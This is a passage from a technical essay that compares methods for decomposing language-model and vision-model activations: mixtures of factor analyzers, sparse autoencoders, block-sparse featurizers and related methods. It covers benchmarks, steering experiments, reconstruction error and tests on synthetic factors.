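Here μ_k is the centroid of a region, and the columns of W_k, called loadings, span the directions in which the region varies. The coordinates z follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The noise ε is independent across the dimensions of the activation, and all components share its diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. Each region is thus a Gaussian with covariance C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, and the probability density of an activation is

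p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k)

where π_k is the share of activations that component k generates. Training adjusts the centroids, loadings, noise and shares to minimise the average of −log p(x), which makes the observed activations as likely as possible.

Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that component k generated x, which is its responsibility for x:

r_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x; μ_j, C_j)

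The description of an activation usually consists of the centroid of one region and an offset within that region. The data determine the subspace that a region's loadings span, but not the individual loadings, because rotating them among themselves leaves C_k unchanged. A single loading therefore need not correspond to a single factor.

An MFA is less sensitive to dominant factors than k-means. Its likelihood depends on the squared distance

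(x − μ_k)ᵀ C_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

which gives less weight to directions in which the region or the noise varies a lot. If one coordinate is very noisy everywhere, its large entry in Ψ reduces its influence. A factor can also vary along the loadings without moving the activation into another region. This protection is limited, because each region has only a few loadings. Training also starts from k-means centroids, and Shafran and colleagues found that the starting point affects the result, since fully random centroids often led to poor solutions.

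They trained twelve mixtures on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using two layers of each model and 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components. Every component had ten loadings. Each mixture used 100 million activations computed on text from the Pile, a large text collection, so a component in the largest mixtures had about 3,000 activations on average.

### Broad and narrow regions

Some regions were narrow and others broad. A narrow region in Llama centred on the token "National", and its loadings separated contexts such as historic registers, sports leagues and government committees. A broad region covered film and fiction genres, with loadings for fantasy, television comedy and crime. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to label a sample of regions, based on the contexts that best fitted each one. In a check on 29 regions, its labels agreed perfectly with those of three human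 annotators.

In Gemma, adding components increased the share of narrow regions, which mostly follow the token, but in Llama most regions were still broad with 32,000 components. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture, such as normalisation and attention design, may partly explain this. Under the sum model, another possible explanation is that the token part accounts for more of the variance in Gemma and the topic part for more in Llama.

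Loadings in narrow regions were more often syntactic, and those in broad regions more often semantic. With more components, semantic loadings became more common overall. This is also consistent with a sum of subspaces, because once a region fixes the token, only the context can vary. However, the labels for loadings are less reliable. Agreement between human annotators was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

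Larger themes often extended over several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions within a neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues examined the three centroids nearest to each of 670 components. At least one of the three shared the component's theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Even on the one-subspace view, then, a single region sometimes covers only part of a concept.

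### Are the parts easier to interpret?

Shafran and colleagues compared how well people can interpret the parts that MFAs and SAEs return. They decomposed 50 activations with each method, judged which parts were interpretable in context, and computed

(total length of the interpretable parts) / (total length of all parts)

MFAs averaged 0.96 and SAEs 0.29. On average, 75% of the active SAE atoms were not interpretable from the context. A centroid and an offset are also much easier to read than a list of dozens of atoms.

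The gap probably overstates the difference, because the two methods were tested differently. For an SAE atom, a language model judged whether an existing description of the atom related to the context. For an MFA offset, human annotators judged whether the activation and its nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that was absent or weaker among the farthest points. An offset with ten coordinates can pass this test if just one of them is meaningful.

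The lengths also favour MFAs. An MFA's centroid is an absolute position, so it includes the average of all activations, and that average counts as interpretable whenever the centroid does. An SAE puts such a constant into its bias, which is not scored. The score also leaves out whatever a method fails to reconstruct, so a short description can score well while omitting much of the activation.

### Finding and changing a variable

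The MIB benchmark tests more directly whether regions matter to the model's behaviour. A method must find the part of an activation that carries a known variable and change the model's answer by intervening on that part. In one task the variable is the continent of an entity named in the prompt, and in another it is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The scores below are accuracies in percent.

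| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
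| Llama-3.1, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

DBM and DAS are supervised methods. DBM learns a mask that selects useful components. The MFA and SAE scores also depend on such a mask, which selects among the parts of each MFA or SAE. MFAs beat SAEs on all eight variables and beat DBM on five. On continents, they slightly outperformed DAS, the strongest supervised method in the comparison.

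For the benchmark, Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs with 25 to 250 components on its training prompts instead of using the large mixtures described above. Little varies across those prompts besides the variables of interest, so clustering is easier than on general text.

They also tested whether the regions were necessary. A single factor analyzer, with one subspace and no clusters, matched the MFA on continents, countries and languages. On answer positions it scored only 35.0% for Gemma and 34.8% for Llama, far below the MFA. They took this as evidence that local structure matters in harder tasks, but PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9% and 74.3% on the same task. The single factor analyzer may have failed because it had too few dimensions, with only as many loadings as one component of the mixture.

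The centroids and offsets carried different information. When Shafran and colleagues used only the centroids in Gemma, accuracy hardly changed for continents, countries and languages but fell from 80% to 39% for answer positions.

### Steering towards a centroid

To steer a model, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way towards a centroid:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k

They applied this while the model continued the prompt "I think that", trying 15 values of α. Another language model rated how well the continuations expressed the intended concept and how fluent they were. For SAEs, they used the usual method of adding a multiple of an atom to the activation. They scored each method by its best combined rating across the 15 settings.

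MFA centroids had a median score roughly twice that of SAE atoms on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8 of Llama. They scored higher because the generated text expressed the concept more strongly. The text was somewhat less fluent. In the early Gemma layer, for example, fluency on a scale from 0 to 2 was 0.84–0.87 for MFAs and 0.97 for SAEs. Adding components did not consistently improve the results. Stating the concept in the prompt and using a supervised steering method both worked better than MFAs or SAEs.

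Success with centroids is compatible with both models. If activations are sums, setting α to 0.5 halves every contribution from the prompt and adds half of every contribution in the centroid. That should push the output strongly towards the centroid's topic, even if the centroid doesn't isolate a single factor. In one test, adding the centroid instead of moving towards it lowered the score from 0.24 to 0.124. This makes sense under either model, because the centroid includes the average activation, and adding that average a second time takes the activation far from its usual range.

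### What a region captures that a direction does not

An SAE atom typically becomes active when an activation extends far enough in some direction, with no upper limit, whereas a region is bounded on all sides. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed why this difference can matter, using clusters in a plane, some close to the origin and others farther out. No straight line separates a cluster near the origin from all the others. Two common types of SAE scored at most 0.5 on such a cluster, where a score of 1 means that a unit responds to every member and nothing else.

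Their alternative, SpaDE, scored 1.0. It compares an activation x with learned prototypes w_i and computes

z = Sparsemax(−λd), where d_i = ‖x − w_i‖²

Sparsemax turns the negative distances into nonnegative weights that add up to one, with zero weight for distant prototypes. The number of active prototypes can vary, so SpaDE can use more for a cluster with more dimensions. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best units matched the parts of speech perfectly.

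A word in that grammar has only one part of speech at a time, and Hindupur and colleagues note that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts. They did not test SpaDE on a large language model. The one-subspace and sum models agree when concepts are mutually exclusive. When several factors are active at once, SpaDE's prototypes are landmarks, so the lemma of Bhalla and colleagues applies to them.

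Regions can also represent interactions. In the weekday example, 11 vectors describe a purely additive grid, but each of the 35 centroids can be anywhere. The extra freedom, equivalent to 24 vectors, can capture what is specific to a combination, such as a meaning that "National" has only in the names of sports leagues. Earlier sections described growing interactions between words and grammatical classes. A sum of separate parts leaves out these interactions unless it has an extra factor for each combination.

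A region also specifies how activations vary around its centroid. In a narrow Gemma region for the word "developing", separate loadings promoted words about symptoms, countries and drug research. A dictionary of directions could contain all three directions, but it would not record that they are the main alternatives for this word.

One observation favours the sum model, though. Shafran and colleagues report that moving an activation along a region's loadings often promoted the same subtheme even when the activation was outside the region. The sum model predicts parallel copies of a subspace, which would behave this way. The evidence is a set of selected examples, so it does not show how often loadings have the same effect outside their region.

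### How much of the activation is left out?

Bhalla and colleagues trained an MFA and SpaDE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B to compare them with their SAEs. The MFA explained about 55% of the variance and SpaDE about 62%, while SAEs with 64 to 256 active atoms explained 84–89%. The main experiments used only SAEs that explained more than 85%. Taken at face value, describing each activation with one subspace, as the MFA does, misses almost half of the variation in this layer. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, the variance is spread over hundreds of components, so one or two dimensions with very high variance probably do not explain the gap to the SAEs.

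However, the comparison may not be fair. Bhalla and colleagues do not report how many components or loadings their MFA had, or how many coefficients were active in either method. If the MFA had ten loadings per component, as in the study by Shafran and colleagues, it described each activation with one label and ten coordinates, while the SAEs had at least 64 coefficients. The choice of atoms also carries more information than the choice of a region, since choosing 64 of 32,768 atoms takes about 664 bits and choosing one of 32,000 regions takes about 15.

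The sum model predicts a low score for such a small description. Suppose an activation is the sum of 51 factors with equal variance, each with two possible values. Regions that fix 15 of these factors require 2¹⁵ = 32,768 components, and ten loadings can cover ten more factors. Together, these 25 factors account for 25/51 of the variance, or 49%. But the one-subspace model can also produce a low score. If each region varied in 50 dimensions, ten loadings would leave much of the variance unexplained.

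Shafran and colleagues measured reconstruction error on ten million activations from Wikipedia and found a smaller gap. The table gives mean squared errors, which can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | k-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
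| Llama-3.1, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The SAEs had clearly lower errors at layer 6 of Gemma and layer 22 of Llama. At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest MFA did slightly better than the SAE. The result for layer 8 of Llama seems to come from a problem with that particular SAE, because even k-means with 1,000 centroids had an error of 0.007, less than a third of the SAE's.

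The ten loadings clearly help, since the MFAs had roughly a quarter to a third less error than k-means with the same number of components. Adding components also helps, but by less as their number grows. At layer 6 of Gemma, increasing the number from 1,000 to 8,000 reduced the error by 0.202, and increasing it to 32,000 reduced the error by another 0.096.

An MFA can approximate a sum well with centroids that each combine many factors, so reconstruction error cannot show whether a method has found the right parts. Fel and colleagues tested a standard MFA on synthetic sums with known parts, and it failed to recover those parts.

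## Which model recovers the right parts when the truth is known?

The true factors of real activations are unknown, so researchers can directly check whether a method finds the right factors only on artificial data, where they choose the factors themselves. The most direct comparison of the two models is a benchmark by Fel and colleagues that uses such data.

### 128 factors in 128 dimensions

Half of the 128 factors in the benchmark are line segments, which suit an SAE because each needs only one direction. The other half are circles, flat disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), which each need two or three dimensions. A random orthonormal basis places each shape in a 128-dimensional space. The dimensions of the factor subspaces add up to nearly 240, so the subspaces must overlap.

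Fel and colleagues generate each data point by picking four factors at random, picking a random position on each factor's shape and adding the four contributions, with no noise. They also centre every shape and rescale it so that its contributions have a root-mean-square length of one. Without this step, a method could do well by fitting the largest shapes and ignoring the smallest. They train the methods on 300,000 points and evaluate them on another 100,000.

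The score measures how well one learned unit reconstructs one factor. For each factor, Fel and colleagues find the unit whose activity best predicts when the factor is present. On the points that contain the factor, they compare the unit's contribution m̂ with the true contribution m:

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

Here m̄ is the factor's mean contribution. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the mean every time scores 0. Each SAE atom has only one dimension, so an SAE may use as many atoms as the factor has dimensions. Each method runs at the best settings from a sweep.

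| Method | Mean R² per factor |
|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the active subspaces | 0.99 |
| BSFs (three variants) | 0.93–0.97 |
| MFA, with its subspaces decoded additively | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, with two changes | 0.85 |
| SMixAE, as published | 0.71 |
| SAE | about 0.53 |
| MFA, as published | 0.38 |

For comparison, a method that reconstructed one of the four contributions perfectly and left out the other three would score 0.25 on average. MFA scores only slightly higher.

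The SAE can add contributions, but it breaks each curved shape into pieces and spreads them over many atoms. Bhalla and colleagues had seen the same thing in an earlier version of the benchmark, with 48 shapes and four active per point. They trained SAEs with 3 to 25 active atoms, and recovery was best at around four. With fewer active atoms, unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with far more, each shape activated many redundant ones.

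SMixAE is an autoencoder that Francel proposed in 2026. Its hidden layer is divided into small groups of coordinates called experts, and it uses the experts with the largest coordinates. Francel had already noted that it does poorly on this task. Fel and colleagues raised its score from 0.71 to 0.85 by allowing negative coordinates and by selecting experts separately for each data point instead of across a batch. Both changes make it more like a BSF.

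### How a block-sparse featurizer works

A BSF processes an activation x in three steps. A linear encoder first computes

u = W_enc x + c

and cuts the result into blocks u_1, …, u_G of a few numbers each. The second step keeps the k blocks with the greatest length ‖u_g‖ and sets the others to zero, which gives the code z. Finally, a linear decoder adds the contributions of the remaining blocks:

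x̂ = Σ_g D_g z_g

Suppose the encoder returns the blocks (3,4), (1,0) and (0,−2), and k is 2. Their lengths are 5, 1 and 2, so the BSF keeps the first and third blocks unchanged, including the −2. Most SAEs set negative numbers to zero. Doing that here would confine each block's contributions to one quadrant of its plane, so a block could not represent a whole circle around the origin, which passes through all four quadrants.

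This is the Vanilla BSF, whose encoder and decoder are separate matrices. In the Grassmannian BSF, each D_g has orthonormal columns and the encoder reuses the decoder, so u_g = γ D_gᵀ x, with a single learned scale γ. The Group Lasso BSF has no fixed k. It shortens every block by a learned threshold θ_g:

z_g = max(1 − θ_g/‖u_g‖, 0) · u_g

With a threshold of 1, the block (3,4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), and any block shorter than 1 becomes zero. This variant's training loss also includes a penalty proportional to the total length of its blocks. All three variants learn by reducing the reconstruction error, and they encode new activations without an iterative search.

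### Why the penalty counts blocks

As explained earlier, if each factor in the sum model is independently on with probability π, the most probable code minimises half the squared error plus a penalty λ for each active block. The size of λ follows from the prior. If an active factor's coordinates are spread evenly over a ball of volume V, a code z with K of its m blocks active has the prior density

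p(z) = (1 − π)^(m−K) · (π/V)^K

Each active block therefore lowers the log-probability by log((1 − π)V/π). Multiplying this by the noise variance σ² puts it on the same scale as the squared error:

λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π)

In the benchmark, a factor is on in one of every 32 points. For a two-dimensional factor whose coordinates fill a disk of radius one, V is 3.14 and λ is about 4.6σ². Using another block is then worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more than 9.2σ².

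An SAE's penalty, by contrast, counts every atom, so it is three times as large for a sphere represented with three atoms as for a line. When few atoms can be active, approximating each small patch of the sphere with its own atom incurs a smaller penalty. Fel and colleagues think this is why SAEs break up curved shapes.

The derivation assumes the dictionary D is known, but a BSF has to learn it. The benchmark also departs slightly from the prior, because exactly four factors are on in every point. λ is zero without noise, but as the noise shrinks towards zero, the most probable code becomes the exact decomposition with the fewest blocks.

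### Why a mixture gets sums wrong

An MFA generates each data point from a single component, so Fel and colleagues describe it as a block model in which exactly one block is on. A trained MFA reconstructs a point by averaging the components' reconstructions, weighted by their responsibilities. Each responsibility is the probability that the component generated the point, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 mean that one of two equally likely components generated it, not that each supplied half.

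For example, using planes A and B from the first section, the point (3,4,1,2) is the sum of (3,4,0,0) in plane A and (0,0,1,2) in plane B. Each plane's component reconstructs only the part in its own plane. Averaging the two reconstructions with equal weights gives (1.5, 2, 0.5, 1), which is half of the true point. Even the best weights for an average, 5/6 and 1/6, leave a squared error of 4.17, compared with 5 for plane A alone. Adding the two reconstructions leaves no error.

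Fel and colleagues explain the failure by saying that no weighted average of points in the individual subspaces can reach their sum. This is not quite right for whole planes, since (3,4,1,2) is the midpoint of (6,8,0,0) in A and (0,0,2,4) in B. The model's average falls short because it combines each component's best estimate of the point, and these estimates are not twice as long as the contributions from A and B, as the midpoint requires.

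An MFA could in principle give each support pattern its own component, but the benchmark has 10.7 million patterns. The MFA's overall reconstruction levels off at an R² of about 0.47.

### Repairing the mixture

Fel and colleagues fix this by using several components for each data point instead of one. They treat the subspaces learned by the MFA as the blocks of a dictionary. For each data point, they select the k subspaces that fit best, solve for the coordinates in all of them jointly by least squares, and add the contributions. This raises the score from 0.38 to 0.88.

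So the MFA had learned subspaces close to those of the factors, although its model cannot combine them. This is probably because an active factor is much larger in its own directions than the other contributions are. The other three contributions have a total squared length of about 3, spread over 128 dimensions, or about 0.023 per direction. A two-dimensional factor puts a squared length of 1 into two directions, or 0.5 in each, about 21 times as much. A component whose loadings span that plane therefore makes points containing the factor much more probable, even if it treats everything else in them as noise.

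Two details weaken the result somewhat. First, Fel and colleagues mention an optional last step that briefly trains the subspaces further as a BSF, and it is unclear from their description whether the 0.88 includes it. If it does, the sum model helped to shape the subspaces as well as combine them. Second, the repair uses only the loadings and drops the centroids. This matters little in the benchmark, where every factor is centred on zero, but in language models the centroids carried much of the information about variables such as continents and countries.

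Fel and colleagues call the additive decoding a heuristic, because it no longer matches any probabilistic model, and they suggest a mixture-like model with several active factors as future work. A trained MFA that reconstructs activations poorly may still have found good subspaces. Shafran and colleagues have released their mixtures for Llama and Gemma, so others could decode those additively too and measure how much of the missing variance this recovers.

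### A benchmark made for sums

The unmodified MFA was almost certain to score low on this benchmark because the data are sums of four factors and it assumes one. Its low score shows that a mixture is the wrong model for sums, but not that neural network activations are sums.

Other choices in the test's design also suit BSFs. Every combination of four factors is equally likely, so no two factors occur together more often than chance. All factors have the same typical length, whereas in a real network a few may be much larger than the rest, and a rule that keeps the longest blocks could miss the small ones. The sweep can also find the right number of active blocks, which nobody knows for real activations. The data has no noise, which makes the test easier for every method, and Bhalla and colleagues' earlier version had only a negligible amount.

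A fair counterpart would draw each point from a mixture of, say, 128 components, each with its own centroid and three loadings. With 300,000 points, each component would have about 2,300, which is plenty. The score would measure whether a method finds the right component for each point and reconstructs the point's offset within it.

MFA should do well on such data. A BSF might too if it were limited to one block per point, because a four-dimensional block can contain a centroid and three loadings. But blocks have no centres, so a BSF would be poor at separating regions that lie in the same subspace and differ only in their centroids. If it had to use four blocks per point, it could also split a single region over several blocks. The result would depend on how much the experimenter used knowledge of the data to set up the BSF.

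Parts of this reverse test have been done. Hindupur and colleagues ran a small version with clusters in a plane, where the SAEs did worse than a method based on prototypes. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies data in which each point lies on one of several manifolds. It starts from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each point as a list of random numbers with learned means and spreads. A VAE fills the coordinates it does not need with pure noise, and its decoder must learn to ignore them. The decoder can usually do this only by ignoring the same coordinates for all points, so different manifolds cannot easily use different coordinates.

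Lu and colleagues' method, VAEase, multiplies each coordinate by one minus its spread before decoding. A coordinate of pure noise has a spread of one, so it becomes zero for that point but remains available for others. They prove that the best possible solutions of their training objective recover certain unions of manifolds. In their experiments, VAEase estimated the manifolds' dimensions better than SAEs, ordinary VAEs and diffusion models, and it gave sparser codes for language model activations at a similar reconstruction error. These results show that an autoencoder can handle data where each point lies on one manifold when its sparsity adapts to each point. The experiments did not compare MFAs with BSFs, however, so they do not show how much worse a BSF would do on a mixture.

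### Factors that split across blocks

A second team, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), repeated the benchmark with correlated factors in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They used the same sizes, with 128 factors, 128 dimensions, four active factors and 300,000 points. They trained a Grassmannian BSF with 256 blocks of three dimensions, and an SAE with the same number of parameters. They also tried two ways of grouping the SAE's atoms after training, based on which atoms are active together.

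| Method | R², independent factors | R², correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, raw atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The BSF still did best when some factors tended to occur together, which resolves one of the doubts about the original benchmark. Grouping atoms by joint activity did worse in this case because atoms of different factors can also be active together.

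But 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues report. Different settings may explain part of the gap. They used the best result of a sweep, and their Grassmannian BSF also learns the scale γ, which Jerpelea and Ananthram leave out.

They trace much of the loss to factors that split across blocks. In ten training runs that differed only in the random seed, most segments, spheres, helices and tori each fit in one block almost every time. Other shapes sometimes needed two blocks to reach an R² of 0.8, or did not reach it even with eight. The factors that split varied between runs, and each factor fit in a single block at least once, so no shape was impossible to learn.

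Using 128 or 512 blocks instead of 256 did not help. Allowing more active blocks made the results worse, and with eight per point, every factor split. This is a problem for real activations, where the right number of active blocks is unknown.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 split pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same factor at about the third pass through the data, and for a while their subspaces became more alike. The subspaces then moved apart until they were nearly orthogonal, each covering directions that the other missed. Removing either block would then have increased the error, so nothing in training pushed them to merge. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand why the split persists, because the two blocks would reconstruct the factor best if both were active, and often they are not both active.

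Tournament Top-K, the proposed remedy, changes the selection step. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. If two blocks come to overlap strongly, the one that has won more of these comparisons permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 0.77 to 0.90. The remedy might cause problems in a network with heavy superposition, where two different factors can have overlapping subspaces and still need to be active together.

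The opposite error also occurred, with a three-dimensional block sometimes containing up to three separate line segments. To prevent this, Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but none of the four selection rules they tried matched factors with blocks of the right size. In the plain version, larger blocks tended to be longer and were selected too often, while a correction for size led to the smallest blocks being selected too often. A correct assignment would have had a lower error than blocks of equal size, but training did not find it.

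### Blocks in vision models

Fel and colleagues also trained BSFs on the final layer of the vision model DINOv3, where each image patch has an activation of 768 numbers. The true factors are unknown here, so they compared methods by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation with a given accuracy:

L(x) = log₂ C(G,k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

The first term specifies which k of the G blocks are active. The second covers their coordinates, and the third covers the residual r that the blocks leave unexplained. The last covers the dictionary and is divided among the N activations.

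To choose a sensible accuracy, they rounded the activations more and more coarsely and checked when performance on three tasks began to drop. Image classification and segmentation were hardly affected until the R² of the rounded activations fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

Blocks save bits in the first term. Specifying which 16 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 148 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an SAE with the same total number of directions has 12,288 atoms, and specifying which 48 are active takes about 449 bits. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual, but they require more coordinates.

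At an R² of 0.8, the Grassmannian BSF gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and it beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. The Vanilla BSF did best with blocks of one to three dimensions, and a one-dimensional block is an SAE atom. The Group Lasso BSF did best with larger blocks but left larger residuals. Fel and colleagues advise against giving much weight to the exact sizes, because description length changes little near each minimum.

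This comparison is between two forms of the sum model, so we can't use it to choose between sums and mixtures. Fel and colleagues also computed description lengths for MFAs and found them high, because an MFA gives every component some weight and the description has to include them all. Keeping only the most probable component made the descriptions much shorter, with little change in R². The shorter version is fairer, because under the one-subspace model, one label and one set of coordinates are enough to describe a point.

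Earlier sections cited an average of two to four dimensions per concept, even for blocks of sixteen. That figure is the stable rank, roughly the total variance in a block divided by the variance along its strongest direction. Fel and colleagues also report the effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions. For the Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs, it was 60–66% of the sixteen dimensions, or about ten. The two measures can differ this much if one direction dominates. For example, a block with a third of its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over the other fifteen has a stable rank of 3 and an effective rank of about 11.5.

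A block can also have fewer dimensions than a factor, if the factor is split among several blocks, or more, if the block merges several factors. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and the image-and-text model CLIP, and found that most features were split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a feature.

Researchers can know the truth for a few factors in a real network by controlling them in the input. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, such as a bunny and a teapot, while moving the sun around them. They then searched for blocks that varied with the lighting. On all twelve objects, one block's length followed the brightness of the scene at every height of the sun, and another followed the amount of shadow. The sum model predicts a brightness factor that is present together with many different objects. However,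 Fel and colleagues found these blocks by searching for a match with lighting, and they did not do a corresponding search among the regions of an MFA.

A similar check used InceptionV1, an older image classifier with well-known neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. A single 16-dimensional block covered all the angles, whereas each neuron or SAE atom covered a narrow range. As the curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the variation in the block had one cycle per turn, 18% had two, and 12% had three. Noise of the same strength put only 0.04% into each of the two faster patterns, so they come from the network.

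These results may not hold for text. Fel and colleagues suspect that BSFs would be poorly suited to language or video if applied directly, as SAEs are to curved shapes. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun also expect different domains to need different methods.

### Do networks learn sums when the world has parts?

The benchmark tests whether methods can separate a sum into its parts, but not whether networks form such sums. Shai and colleagues could test whether networks do so using small transformers trained on five hidden processes, because they knew both what the network should represent and how many dimensions each solution needs.

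Three numbers describe what can be known about the hidden state of each process. A joint code for all five processes takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers, but normalisation fixes one of them, which leaves the 242 dimensions mentioned earlier. Normalisation also leaves two dimensions for each single process, so a sum of five separate codes takes ten. If the processes are independent given the tokens, the joint description is the product of the five separate ones, and the sum loses no information. A joint code resembles clustering by support pattern because both treat every combination as new.

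The networks learned a solution close to the sum, as the first section described. This doesn't seem to be due to a lack of space. The main experiments used activations with only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but networks with 480 dimensions, enough for either solution, behaved in much the same way.

Shai and colleagues found each of the five subspaces by holding four processes fixed, varying the fifth, subtracting the mean and applying PCA. They repeated this for many settings of the fixed processes. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while the activations from all five experiments together had 12, so the subspaces were nearly but not perfectly orthogonal.

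The separation began before the first transformer block. Each token stands for a combination of five hidden symbols, three with three possible values and two with four. Describing the symbols separately takes 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions, and the network's learned table of token vectors had about 12 important dimensions. The network had learned which tokens shared a hidden symbol using only the statistics of the sequences.

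Separate subspaces also appeared when each process depended on the ones before it in a chain. This dependence made the processes correlated, but describing each one separately still lost no information once the tokens were known.

A harder test replaced some tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five processes and a random one carries none, so uncertainty about which tokens are random ties the network's estimates of the processes together in a way that a pure sum cannot represent. Even so, at every noise level, the networks' activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% random tokens, they stayed close to ten. With more noise, the networks gradually added dimensions and recovered information that the sum had lost.

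Other kinds of network showed the preference less clearly. In small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, about ten dimensions also captured 95% of the variance. In larger ones, the variance spread more smoothly over many dimensions, even when they had too few dimensions for the full joint code. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, showed this spread at smaller sizes. In all of these networks, a linear readout could recover each of the five processes.

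## How can the parts be found if data points cannot be clustered?

Under the sum model, the activation for "Monday" in a legal text has no single label, but an atom or a direction in activation space that contributes only to the weekday part does. Researchers can therefore sort atoms or directions into factors instead of activations. There are also far fewer atoms than activations. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms on 500 million tokens, or thousands of tokens per atom.

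Researchers have tried grouping the atoms of a trained SAE, dividing the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces, and training an autoencoder whose units are small subspaces from the start.

### Grouping the atoms of a trained SAE

An SAE has to spread a circle over several atoms, and atoms that cover neighbouring parts of the circle point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues use this to search for factors in four steps:

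1. Compute the cosine similarity of the atoms and put similar atoms in the same group.
2. For one group G, keep only the tokens on which at least one of its atoms is active.
3. Rebuild each of these activations from the group alone, x̂_G = Σ_{i∈G} f_i d_i, where d_i is an atom and f_i its coefficient.
4. Apply PCA to the rebuilt vectors and look for structure.

The third step relies on the sum model. A weekday's activation also contains information about topic and position, but the partial sum leaves this out if other atoms represent it. The procedure therefore doesn't need templates or within-sentence centring.

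In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 into 1,000 groups with spectral clustering and inspected about half by hand. Three of these showed circles, for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. Mistral 7B had too many atoms for this method, so they linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected piece as a group. A chain of intermediate atoms can then join two atoms on opposite sides of a circle. Of roughly 2,700 groups at layer 8, one contained the weekday circle and one the month circle, but they found no year circle. The word "winter" fell between December and January, and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday.

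The weekday and month circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone and needs at least three dimensions.

Engels and colleagues also tested the procedure on synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, and it recovered both almost exactly. But each point lay on only one of the circles, so the one-subspace model also held and clustering the points could have worked. The test therefore does not show that the procedure separates factors that are active together.

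### Measuring whether a plane is one unit

An earlier section gave the definition of an irreducible feature, one that no rotation and shift can split into parts that are independent or never active together. Two indices turn this definition into measurements on a two-dimensional plot f. The separability index is

S(f) = min over rotations of I(a; b)

where a and b are the two coordinates after rotation, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. If the plot combines two independent factors at right angles, some rotation lines up the axes with them and S is zero. On a circle, every rotation leaves the coordinates dependent, because knowing one of them narrows the other to two values.

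The mixture index looks for parts that are never active together:

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

M is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line, where ε = 0.1 sets the band's width. If only one of two one-dimensional factors is active at a time, each factor's points lie on a line, and a band around that line contains many points, so M is high. A low M and a high S suggest a single two-dimensional unit.

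The weekday plot had S = 0.95 bits and M = 0.475, meaning that almost half of its points fit in one narrow band. This is presumably because the tokens clump around seven positions and a band can pass through several clumps. Engels and colleagues averaged S and M over several planes per group and ranked all 1,000 groups by (1 − M) · S. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The ranking is useful for narrowing down hundreds of plots, but a high score does not guarantee an interpretable factor, and the ranking could miss factors that need more than two dimensions at once.

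### Capture, shattering and dilution

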